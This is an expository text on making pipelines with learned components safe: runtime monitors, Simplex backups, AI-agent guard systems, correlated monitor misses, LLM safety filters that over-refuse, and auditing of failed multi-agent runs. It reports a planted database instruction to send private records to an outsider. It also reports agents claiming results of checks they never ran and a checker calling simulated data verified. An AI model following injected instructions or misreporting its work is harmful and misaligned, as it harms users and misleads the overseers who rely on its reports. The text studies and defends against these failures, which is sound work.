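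The task did not authorise changes to user accounts. A fixed checker could have refused the renaming regardless of the agent's reasons, but it could not have made the agent ask the right person.

The same approach works in a model checker. Engineers can describe a learned component as one that may issue any command its checker permits, at any time. If the invariant still holds, it holds however the component behaves, so retraining does not affect the proof. But the proof may fail because of commands the component would never issue. Engineers then have to tighten the component's checker, which may block useful actions, or make an assumption about the component that they cannot prove.

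### Layered contracts

Control engineers distinguish safety, which means that something bad never happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. In *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026) split control between a planner, which chooses a target at regular intervals, and a faster, lower-level controller, which moves the equipment towards that target. The controller alone is responsible for safety, while both are needed for liveness, which here means reaching the goal.

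For example, suppose a planner sets a room's target temperature every hour. The heating controller can bring the room within 0.5 °C of a new target in 40 minutes, as long as the target has moved by no more than 2 °C. Their contracts have to satisfy three conditions:

- **Downward:** the planner's guarantee that it moves the target by at most 2 °C implies the heating controller's assumption.
- **Upward:** the heating controller's guarantee that the room ends the hour within 0.5 °C of the target implies the planner's assumption about the error in its predictions.
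- **Timing:** the hour between targets is at least as long as the 40 minutes that the room needs.

Under these contracts, each layer depends on the other, but the proof avoids circular reasoning by going one hour at a time. The planner uses the temperature at the end of one hour to set the target for the next, so neither layer needs a result that the other has yet to produce.

Takayama and colleagues place a component called a reference governor between the layers. If the planner's target would lead to an unsafe state, the governor moves the target more slowly or holds it still. A filter on the heater's commands could also keep the room safe, but it would change how the room follows its target, making the planner's predictions unreliable. The governor leaves the heating controller unchanged, so engineers can keep an existing controller and its proof.

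The safety proof holds whatever target the planner sends, as long as outside disturbances stay within a stated limit and the model of the equipment is accurate. In the heating example, an open window on a very cold day could exceed that limit. If the planner cannot find a new plan, it repeats the last target, and the system stays safe but may stop making progress.

Takayama and colleagues tested the method in simulations of an energy store with a battery and a supercapacitor, which handles rapid changes in load. The system stayed within its limits and reached its energy target. The timing condition was stricter than necessary when the controller could compensate for a known load in advance.

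The planner optimises over a written model, but the safety proof does not depend on that, so a learned planner could replace it without weakening the safety guarantee. The guarantee of reaching the goal would need a new proof, because the current proof assumes that each plan brings the system measurably closer to its target, apart from a bounded error. For a learned planner, engineers might have only test results to support that assumption.

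## Monitoring and intervening while the pipeline runs

The safety proof for the layered heating system holds only while disturbances stay within a stated limit. A runtime monitor can check whether such an assumption still holds and start a response when it does not. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how monitors can build on work done before launch, taking the properties to check from verification, and known failures and alarm thresholds from testing.

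### The monitoring loop

Suppose a monitor watches handovers in a mobile cell. It repeats four steps:

1. It reads how many handovers the cell attempted in the last minute and how many failed.
2. It checks a property, for example that no more than 2% failed.
3. It raises an alarm if the property is false for two minutes in a row.
4. It acts on the alarm, for instance by holding back any further cut in transmit power.

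The third step trades speed against false alarms. If 1% of normal minutes exceed the limit by chance, an alarm that sounds after one bad minute would produce about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for a second bad minute would reduce this to about one a week if the minutes were independent, but a real fault would last a minute longer. Bad minutes tend to cluster when traffic is heavy, so there would be more false alarms than this.

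The monitor also needs a suitable action. Here are the main choices when a learned energy-saving application asks to cut the power by 3 dB while handovers are failing:

| Action | What happens to the request | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The power stays the same | The cell saves no energy |
| Modify | The power falls by 0.5 dB | Nobody may have tested the new command |
| Slow down | The power falls in small steps, ten minutes apart | Harm can still build up |
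| Hand over | A fixed night-time schedule replaces the application | The cell loses the benefits of learning |
| Call a person | The power stays the same until an engineer replies | The reply may take minutes |

An action that takes time needs to be checked while it runs as well as before it starts, because conditions can change. For example, someone may step in front of a robot that has permission to carry a box down a corridor. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervising layer that checks each action beforehand, monitors it as it runs, and can interrupt it, restore an earlier state or call a person.

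In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. The five methods that Qin and colleagues used for comparison detected none of those violations, which is unsurprising for filters that check actions only in advance. But even continuous monitoring missed almost four in ten of them. Restoring an earlier state also has limits in the physical world, since a robot cannot undo dropping a glass.

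### Where to place a monitor

A monitor inside a component can read its working data. One at an interface reads the messages and commands that pass between components. A monitor over the whole pipeline compares what several components do, and with what results, over time. Each position suits different faults:

| Position | A fault it could detect | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a component | Uber's software discards a pedestrian's earlier positions | A DynamoDB Enactor's plan goes out of date because another Enactor has acted |
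| At an interface | An Enactor is about to write an old plan over a newer one | The heating and the window work against each other through commands that are each valid |
| Over the whole pipeline | Kubernetes keeps evicting and restarting the same program | A component holds a wrong value that has not yet affected any result |

An interface monitor can stop a command before it takes effect. A whole-pipeline monitor often has to wait for a pattern, such as a program restarting three times in ten minutes, and the pattern may not show which component is at fault.

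Engineers cannot place a monitor inside a closed-source radio application or another company's AI agent. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, call such agents "opaque" and check them only at their boundaries. Where an agent's software allows it, their system also checks events inside the agent, such as a tool's output before the agent reads it.

In one example, one agent retrieves department statistics from a database and another emails a summary. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to send private records to an outsider. A check inside the database agent could detect the instruction. At the interface, a fixed rule could stop that agent from contacting the email service directly, and a language model could check whether a message to the email agent contains private data or names a recipient the user did not authorise.

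MAS-Guard can respond to an event in four ways: allow it, send the agent feedback so it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block it. If checks disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest response. This rule is predictable, but it accumulates false alarms from every check. If three checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless events, together they block up to 6%.

In tests with three agent models on six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the attack success rate by 71.5–86.3%. Performance on harmless tasks stayed within the range that Kachuee and colleagues had set from the unguarded agents' results. A coding agent wrote the policies after reading each benchmark's documentation and sample cases not used in the tests. The results therefore apply best where policy writers know what kinds of attack to expect.

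MAS-Guard must also be able to intercept the events it checks. A monitor on the agents' message channel would miss agents that communicate through shared storage, as the OpenAI agents did. Models' written reasoning may also be becoming a weaker source of evidence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

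### Switching to a trusted backup

When a learned controller gets into trouble, blocking its commands may not be safe. A moving car still needs someone or something to steer it. Engineers therefore often pair the learned controller with a simpler one, in a design called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system, but has no safety guarantee.
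- The safe controller is simple enough to analyse and can bring the system out of danger.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Consider a warehouse robot moving towards an obstacle at speed v. The monitor checks it every Δ seconds, the learned controller can accelerate it by at most a, and the safe controller can brake at b. If the brakes respond at once, the learned controller may stay in charge until the next check only if the distance to the obstacle is more than

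vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the farthest the robot could travel before the next check. The last term gives the distance it would then need to stop from its highest possible speed.

With v = 2 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to switch when the robot is 1.31 metres from the obstacle. With a check every half second, that distance rises to 2.69 metres. A monitor that waited until the robot was half a metre away would report the danger too late for the brakes to prevent a collision.

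The safe controller also limits how much the operator can use the learned one. If engineers can guarantee braking of only 1 m/s², the monitor with 0.1-second checks has to take over at 2.41 metres, even when the brakes perform better. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this with a design that calculates the safe region for current conditions and chooses among several safe controllers. The design kept a path-following robot safe when they introduced faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

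The monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. If it did so as soon as the robot was 1.32 metres away, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Returning control only at 2 metres would prevent this, just as the thermostat's margin keeps a heater from switching too often.

A safety filter leaves the learned controller running and changes individual commands, which can interfere less than switching controllers entirely. However, Jäger and colleagues note that such filters must solve an optimisation problem as they run and can cause "chattering", a rapid back-and-forth between commands.

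Some filters rely on a certificate, a function whose values show which states are safe. If the certificate is a neural network, it may be wrong. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying it during operation, for the period just ahead, so that engineers do not have to verify it for every possible state beforehand.

Simplex becomes harder to analyse when a pipeline contains several learned components. *GURU* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for engineering and operations in which learned agents work at several levels. Validated algorithms, such as one for avoiding collisions, back up the agents, and a rules engine chooses between the agents and the algorithms.

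When one component switches to its backup, it changes the conditions for the others. For example, a robot that stops safely may block the aisle that another robot's backup needs. Two safety filters that had each been proven safe on their own let a point cross a limit when they were alternated, and backups can fail in combination in the same way. Engineers therefore have to verify the backups together, including cases in which several take over at once.

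### How REGUARD learns corrections

Switching to the backup gives up everything the learned controller does well. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) present a less drastic method, REGUARD, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. It adjusts the learned controller's commands only in situations where the controller tends to make mistakes. They tested it on three controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers.

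All three do well on average but badly in some conditions. On a fast link that occasionally lost data, Sage slowed down so much that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a hand-written method for the same task. Retraining Sage on difficult cases only partly solved the problem and made its performance worse in normal conditions. The same weights determine its behaviour everywhere, so a change meant for one situation affects the rest.

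A low score does not prove that a controller made a mistake, because some network conditions defeat every method. REGUARD therefore searches for conditions in which another method would have done much better. If e is a sequence of network conditions and J is a method's total score, the controller's regret is

R(e) = J(best reference method, e) − J(learned controller, e).

The reference is usually whichever of several hand-written methods scores highest in those conditions. Engineers restrict the search to realistic conditions, for example by setting a maximum rate of data loss. REGUARD then works as follows:

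1. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, looks for conditions with high regret.
2. REGUARD runs the learned controller and the reference methods under identical conditions.
3. Where the reference did better, REGUARD compares the two methods' actions. It labels the learned controller's situation "back off" if the controller was too aggressive and "push harder" if it was too cautious. In unclear cases it recommends no change.
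4. A second program turns these labels into short rules about the controller's current measurements.
5. The search starts again on the protected controller. REGUARD then relearns all the rules from the old and new cases together, so that later rules do not contradict earlier ones.

When a rule applies to Sage, REGUARD raises or lowers its rate command by a fixed step, within the permitted range. Park's rules address a more specific fault. In one scenario, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers, whereas a simple method that chose the server likely to finish first sent 81.1% of them to idle fast ones. One of the learned rules flags a risk when four conditions hold:

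- The new job is small.
- A particular slow server has a backlog.
- A particular fast server would still have little work after taking the job.
- Work is unevenly spread across the servers.

More rules then make the fast servers available to Park again. An engineer can read all of these rules, although nobody can read the network they correct.

The first round of rules removed most of the performance gap. After three rounds, a new search could find only much smaller gaps:

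| Controller | Share of the gap removed in the first round | Average gap found before any rules | Average gap found after three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pensieve | 85.0% | 4.84 (logarithmic scale) | 1.24 (logarithmic scale) |
| Sage | 80.0% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
| Park | 79.1% | 33.5% | 2.4% |

Hè and colleagues also give Park's starting gap as 43.5% in another comparison, so its exact improvement is uncertain. The rules helped in conditions that other search methods had generated, which suggests that the rules correct general weaknesses. They also narrowed the small gap in normal conditions by between 18.7% and 36.1%, while retraining often widened it.

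The rules are also fast enough to use. Sage has 10 milliseconds for each decision. It used 41.4% of that time without REGUARD and at most 50.1% with it.

These are strong results for performance, but they do not guarantee safety. A large gap could remain even if the search finds only small ones. Hè and colleagues also did not measure fairness between several data flows on the same link, which matters for pipelines. A rule that makes Sage send faster could improve its score by taking capacity from other flows, and if those flows had similar rules, they might all send faster at once.

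### When two checks miss the same failure

A second monitor can catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let M₁ mean that the first check misses a harmful action, and M₂ that the second one does. The chance that both miss it is

P(M₁ and M₂) = P(M₁) · P(M₂ given M₁).

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of harmful actions get past both. But the actions that get past the first check may be harder to detect. If the second check misses 40% of those, 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% get through, eight times as many. An engineer who tested each check separately would find a 5% miss rate in both cases, and would have to test the two together to see the difference.

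He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measure this overlap as a correlation ρ. If both checks miss a share p of harmful actions, the chance that both miss the same one is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 5%, the joint rate of 2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. With a correlation of 1, the second check fails exactly when the first does, so it adds nothing.

Copies of the same software are especially likely to fail together. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern in shared failures is a fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. Volvo's own braking system could have provided this kind of check on Uber's software before the crash in Tempe, but Uber had disabled it.

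He and Yu apply the principle to AI agents that manage cloud services. In one of their examples, an agent tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall, so an ordinary permission check would allow the command. Their system instead sends the proposal to several language models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. The models come from different families, riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto. Without better evidence, the system assumes that models from the same family make highly correlated mistakes.

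He and Yu wrote 500 test scenarios and reported safety results for the clearly safe or unsafe ones in a held-out set. A single model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel of dissimilar models approved 0.3%. The panel also did better than a panel of similar models. However, all its members judge a proposal from the same record of evidence, so a false reading in that record could mislead them all, whatever their design.

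The panel took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is acceptable for a firewall change but far too slow to stop a robot from hitting something.

### One filter or two for a small language model

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared one-stage and two-stage filtering on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The filter, Jev, scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The comparison used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words but have an innocent meaning.

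The one-stage design blocked every prompt with a score of at least 0.5. The two-stage design used three ranges:

- If the prompt scored below 0.3, the model's answer went straight to the user.
- If the prompt scored 0.9 or more, the filter blocked it.
- If the score was in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked that too, blocking it if it scored at least 0.5.

| Design | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
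|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| One stage | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Two stages | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The two-stage design let through more harmful prompts because it gave uncertain prompts a second chance to pass. It also refused fewer safe prompts. For example, the one-stage design blocked the question "What is suicide?", while the two-stage design let the model answer it.

The second check was weak. It reviewed answers to 36 harmful prompts and blocked only seven. Another 11 harmful prompts scored too low for their answers to reach it. The check also blocked answers to six safe prompts. Without it, the same design would have answered 6.5% of harmful prompts and refused only 1.6% of safe ones.

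These figures overstate the harm that got through, because "answered" means only that the model did not refuse. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. Jev also judged each answer without the question, which can help it recognise a harmless answer to an alarming question but also removes context.

Most of the difference between the designs came from where Cognetti and Krishnamachari set the thresholds. When they raised the single filter's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of safe prompts, the same share as the two-stage design, and answered only 4.6% of harmful ones. A two-stage design with better thresholds answered 3.9% of harmful prompts, but they chose those thresholds using the same prompts they measured the result on.

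They therefore also chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%. The best two-stage design on the first set did not use the second check. On the held-out prompts, both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful ones and refused 14.0% of the safe ones, although the thresholds were meant to keep refusals to 10%. One such split cannot prove that a second stage never helps, but the result is a reason to tune a single filter carefully, on separate data, before adding another.

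### A filter that replaced better refusals

A filter can make a system less useful even when it blocks the right requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. The models were supposed to withhold dangerous details but still offer safe help, such as explaining a general safety principle or directing the person to a doctor.

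On its own, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe content in response to only 1.6% of the queries, and a judging model scored its safe helpfulness at 96.2 out of 100. When Li and colleagues placed a separate filter, Llama-Guard-3-1B, in front of it, unsafe responses fell to 0.1%, but the helpfulness score fell to 1.3.

The filter blocked 98.6% of the queries before they reached the model, so users got a generic refusal instead of the model's careful one. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe responses but removed useful guidance from more than a thousand others. It also blocked 74 of 1,000 ordinary clinical questions.

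Whether a strict filter is worthwhile depends on the model behind it. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, gave unsafe content for 61.8% of the same queries, so a strict filter would prevent far more harm there than in front of Llama. For a model that already refuses well, it may be better to check the answer instead, if the check can recognise a safe refusal and let it through. Measuring how many harmful requests a filter blocks would not reveal this difference, since the filter in front of Llama did very well on that measure.

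### When the monitor causes the failure

When harmful actions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million actions, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A person who reviewed every alarm would find that fewer than one in a hundred was real. He and Yu warn that operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly.

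The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. A half-second pause is often acceptable, but shutting down equipment may cause a worse failure than the one the monitor was meant to prevent, as when AWS's load-balancer automation removed healthy equipment during the DynamoDB outage. Limiting how much capacity automation may remove at once would contain such errors, but it would also slow the response when a large part of the system really has failed.

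Delay can also make a correct intervention come too late, which was the risk in Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking. A slow check may also approve a command for conditions that have since changed. To prevent this, He and Yu tie each vote to a numbered state of the system, so the component that carries out the command can check which state the panel judged.

Engineers must also decide what happens when the monitor stops working. A monitor "fails open" if commands still go through without it, and "fails closed" if they are blocked. A payment monitor can usually fail closed, because a late payment does less harm than a fraudulent one. A monitor on a heater's commands might fail open on a mild day, but not if the heater could overheat. In a moving car, neither is safe, so the system needs a backup controller that does not depend on the monitor.

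A monitor can fail in different ways, and each needs its own response. AWS's customer support site, for example, could handle an account-information component that did not respond, but not one that returned invalid data. Engineers therefore need to test what happens when a check returns no result, a late result or a wrong result, as well as when it reports a problem.

A pipeline may keep running after it fails closed at one point. Wang and colleagues scanned the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one language-model agent directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent, and the resulting error ended that agent's work. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. A later component could have processed that text as a real result. To prevent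 this, the program would have to report that the run had stopped and return no answer.

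## Auditing the pipeline as a whole

An auditor who checked each part of Magentic-One separately could have missed the answers that no agent wrote. The content filter was blocking flagged requests as intended, and testing the agents with another model provider might never have triggered the filter.

Good scores for the components do not rule out such failures, because each score describes one component on its own test inputs. Suppose a learned component reads prices from suppliers' quotes and gets 98% of them right. In the other 2% it drops a digit, so the price looks far too low. A rule-based component then compares 20 quotes without error and picks the lowest. If the reading errors are independent, the chance that all 20 prices are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. About one purchase in three therefore goes to a supplier whose price the first component misread. If the rule-based component set aside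 any price below half the median, the misreadings would do little harm.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems, in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. An auditor therefore has to measure the end result, such as the share of purchases made at the right price, and then follow any bad results back through the components.

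### What a usable trace contains

Following a result back requires a trace, the time-ordered record of what each component received, decided and did.

| What the trace should record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version of every model, rule, instruction and tool | The auditor tests a newer component than the one that failed |
| Each component's inputs, as it received them | A sound decision based on a false reading looks like a bad decision |
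| The permissions and policies in force | An action that was allowed at the time looks like a breach of today's stricter policy |
| Rejected, changed and delayed commands | An arbiter that blocked 400 commands looks like one that never met a conflict |
| Times from synchronised clocks | An effect appears to come before its cause |
| What each command changed | A command that the equipment never carried out looks like one that it did |

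Clock errors matter most when components act at nearly the same time. In the DynamoDB outage, one Enactor applied an old plan and another then deleted it. If the two events were 50 milliseconds apart on machines whose clocks differed by 200 milliseconds, the log could show the deletion first. An auditor might then look for a nonexistent fault that let an Enactor apply a deleted plan. Components can reduce this risk by recording which version of the data they last read, which gives an order that doesn't depend on clocks. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash second by second because the car had stored what its software detected and decided.

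Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a record that covers several rows of the table. Fatmi works for the company that makes Faramesh, a system that decides whether an AI agent's actions may go ahead. In one example an agent asks to send an email, and the system holds the request until a person approves it. The record contains:

- a fingerprint of the request, computed from its content;
- the policy version;
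- a fingerprint of the system's state;
- the decision, which may be a refusal;
- the time;
- a fingerprint of the previous record.

If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later fingerprints, so an auditor also needs a copy of a recent fingerprint, kept somewhere that person cannot reach.

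The auditor can later repeat the decision. Given the same request, policy and state, Faramesh again holds the email for approval. In Fatmi's example, it refuses the email under a stricter policy, so an auditor can test whether a proposed policy would have stopped a past incident. The auditor needs a saved copy of the state as well as its fingerprint, because the fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recreate the state. The repeat covers only the permission decision, so it does not explain why the agent tried to send the email.

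*CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, adds two items. For each failure, its developers collect recent changes to the agent's instructions and tools, and the version of the automated judge that marked the case as a failure. If the judge was wrong, correcting the agent could teach it to repeat the judge's mistake.

### Running each change alone, both and neither

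A trace can show that two components were active before a failure, but not that both were necessary for it. An auditor can test this by running the pipeline with a change to one component, with a change to the other, with both changes and with neither.

For example, one team wants to replace the language model that drafts answers for a customer-support service. Another team wants to replace the rule that decides which drafts a person reviews. The error rates are:

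| | Old review rule | New review rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 4% | 3% |
| New model | 3% | 7% |

Each team can truthfully report that its change cuts errors from 4% to 3%. If the improvements added up, the two changes together would give 2%. The actual rate is 7%, so the interaction is

7 − 3 − 3 + 4 = 5 percentage points.

This could happen if the new rule sends a person only the drafts that the model marks as uncertain, and the new model rarely marks any.

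*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, applies the same formula separately to each setting of a third component. If the two results differ, the third component affects how the other two interact.

The auditor also has to consider whether the interaction could be due to chance. The 95% margin of error on the 5-point interaction is about 2.5 points with 1,000 separate cases in each of the four combinations. With 100 in each, it is about 8 points, and the same result would be weak evidence. Using the same cases in all four combinations usually narrows the margin, because differences in difficulty between cases largely cancel out.

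The size of an interaction depends on whether changes in the error rate are measured as differences or as ratios. If two changes each halve a 4% error rate and together reduce it to 1%, the formula gives an interaction of 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1 percentage point, although each change halves the rate with or without the other. In the support example, the interaction is harmful by either measure. Each change alone multiplies the error rate by ¾, so without an interaction the two together would give 2.25%, far below 7%.

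Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, applied this kind of test to a pipeline that answers questions from an encyclopedia. They varied how it searched for evidence, which of three language models wrote the answer, and whether it ran a final step that did nothing. They ran 50 questions through each of the 18 combinations, and another model scored the 900 answers from 0 to 2.

Without search, the smallest model averaged 0.36 and the largest 1.13. With the best search method, they averaged 1.59 and 1.78. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.77 to 0.19, an interaction of −0.58. A team that compared the models only without search would have greatly overestimated the benefit of using the larger one with search.

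Lukassen and colleagues included the useless step to check that their analysis would find no effect there, and it found none. They also shuffled the scores 500 times, and the analysis had a false-positive rate of 4.9%, close to the expected 5%. Two people rescored 61 answers, and their scores closely matched the scoring model's. These checks make the result credible for questions with a known correct answer, but automated scores for tone or helpfulness would need a separate check.

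### Reducing the number of runs

The number of combinations to test grows from four with two changes to 1,024 (2¹⁰) with ten. To test each of those 1,024 combinations on 1,000 cases, an auditor would have to run the pipeline more than a million times.

A partial design uses a selected subset of the combinations. With four components A, B, C and D, an auditor can use 8 of the 16 combinations by switching D on whenever one or all three of the others are on:

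| Run | A | B | C | D |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | Off | On |
| 3 | Off | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | Off | On | On |
| 5 | On | On | Off | Off |
| 6 | On | Off | On | Off |
| 7 | Off | On | On | Off |
| 8 | On | On | On | On |

Each component is on in four runs and off in four, so the auditor can estimate its average effect. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) uses the same kind of design for a chemical product and explains which effects it cannot separate. In the table, A and B have the same setting in exactly the runs where C and D have the same setting. The auditor therefore cannot distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D, and the two can cancel out if they have opposite signs. If the auditor finds something suspicious, a few extra runs can show which interaction is responsible.

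*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses such an eight-run design to test four aids for a coding agent. Two of the aids relied on the same validation program, so their separate effects were hard to distinguish. A partial design works best if each switch controls something the others do not.

To trigger failures rather than measure average effects, auditors can use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings for every group of t components. The eight runs above form a covering array for t = 3. If A, B and C are the three smart-home rules that together let a robot vacuum unlock the front door, run 8 has all three on and the door unlocks.

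The number of tests in a covering array is roughly proportional to

vᵗ log n,

where n is the number of components and v the number of settings for each. Going from 10 components to 100 therefore only about doubles the number of tests. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures it examined, and that none involved more than six. NIST concludes that testing all combinations of four to six factors is nearly as good as testing everything.

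That conclusion applies less well to pipelines with learned components. A fault in ordinary software often appears every time its conditions hold, whereas a language model may fail in one run and succeed in the next. The tests also have to include the relevant conditions. The DynamoDB race depended on one Enactor being slow, so a covering array would have missed it unless it included delay as a factor.

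Strong interactions may also be uncommon. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) reports a test of all 16 combinations of four features in another question-answering pipeline. Only one of the 11 possible interactions was distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance alone would produce. This result and Liu's similar one for agent parts concern average quality, which a rare dangerous combination could leave almost unchanged.

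### Fair decisions that become unfair together

Pipelines can also treat people unfairly when every component is fair by itself. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. If D(u, v) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision, and pᵤ and pᵥ are their chances of a good outcome, then a fair component satisfies

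|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v).

For two equally qualified people, D is zero and their chances must be equal.

Suppose a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete to show the only advertisement on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the jobs, so the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. Ana has just had a baby and is more likely to buy household goods, so the household goods advertiser bids for her 60% of the time and for Beth 20%. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. If both bid, the household goods advertiser wins because it pays more.

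| | Ana | Beth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Household advertiser bids | 60% | 20% |
| Job advertiser bids | 50% | 50% |
| Job advertisement appears | 20% | 40% |

Ana sees the job advertisement only if the household advertiser does not bid, so her chance of seeing it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Beth's chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Ana is half as likely as Beth to see the advertisement, although the job advertiser treats them identically.

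Changing the rule for choosing the winner does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two tasks with non-trivial similarity measures, there are individually fair components that become unfair when they compete, whichever rule the platform uses.

Their remedy is to choose one advertiser at random before either decides whether to bid. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Beth each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. However, the page shows fewer advertisements. Ana sees one 55% of the time instead of 80%, and Beth 35% instead of 60%.

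Fair components can also produce an unfair result without competition. Suppose two colleges each independently admit one applicant with a probability of 30% and another with 20%, and the applicants' qualifications justify that 10-point gap. The chance of getting into at least one college is 51% for the stronger applicant and 36% for the weaker one. This 15-point gap is larger than their qualifications justify, even though each college was fair and both people applied to both.

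Many audits instead compare group averages, which can also mislead. Dwork and Ilvento give an example in which everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the other group, half the people have a 100% chance and half have 50%, so the average is also 75%. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group and 87.5% of the second have at least one acceptance. The group averages now differ, even though individuals' chances have become more similar.

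The opposite error, in which an audit misses unfairness, is more worrying. Suppose the job advertiser finds that its advertisements reach too few women and raises its bids for women. It may still lose the auctions for new mothers and reach more of the other women instead. An auditor who compares only men and women would find equal rates, even though new mothers remain excluded. The job advertiser may not be allowed to collect data on who has children. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components can neither establish nor rule out unfairness in the whole system.

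### Where faults entered 95 failed agent runs

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues audited the full traces of 95 failed runs. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, and seven came from another collection. Who&When contains 58 "hand-crafted" runs from Magentic-One and 126 "algorithm-generated" runs from CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assembles a team of specialists for each task.

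For each run, Wang and colleagues identified the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure:

| What the agents were doing when the fault entered | Runs |
|---|---:|
| Receiving the task and setting its terms | 13 |
| Planning or dividing up the work | 24 |
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking the work | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem or finishing | 5 |

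In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, an agent stated something it had not observed, such as the result of a check it never ran, or passed a placeholder to a tool as real data. In CaptainAgent, the manager sometimes gave its team a garbled or different task, so the specialists never received the user's question.

Faults usually occurred early in the Who&When runs. The median fault came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. An auditor who starts with the last few messages may therefore find only the fault's consequences.

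In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, which still failed.

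An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The usual response was to retry or replan, but no response fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false assumption. Restoring an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the plan or instructions were already wrong.

Wang and colleagues estimate that a separate judge who read the neglected evidence could have reached the fault in 70 runs. They based this estimate on the traces and did not test it by rerunning the systems with such a judge. All the runs had failed, so the study cannot show how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover.

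### Answers that no agent produced

Wang and colleagues noticed Magentic-One's unexplained final answers while reading the traces. They then searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs for the content-filter crash that came before those answers. The crash appeared in 26 of the hand-crafted runs, 25 of which ended with an unexplained answer, and in none of the algorithm-generated runs.

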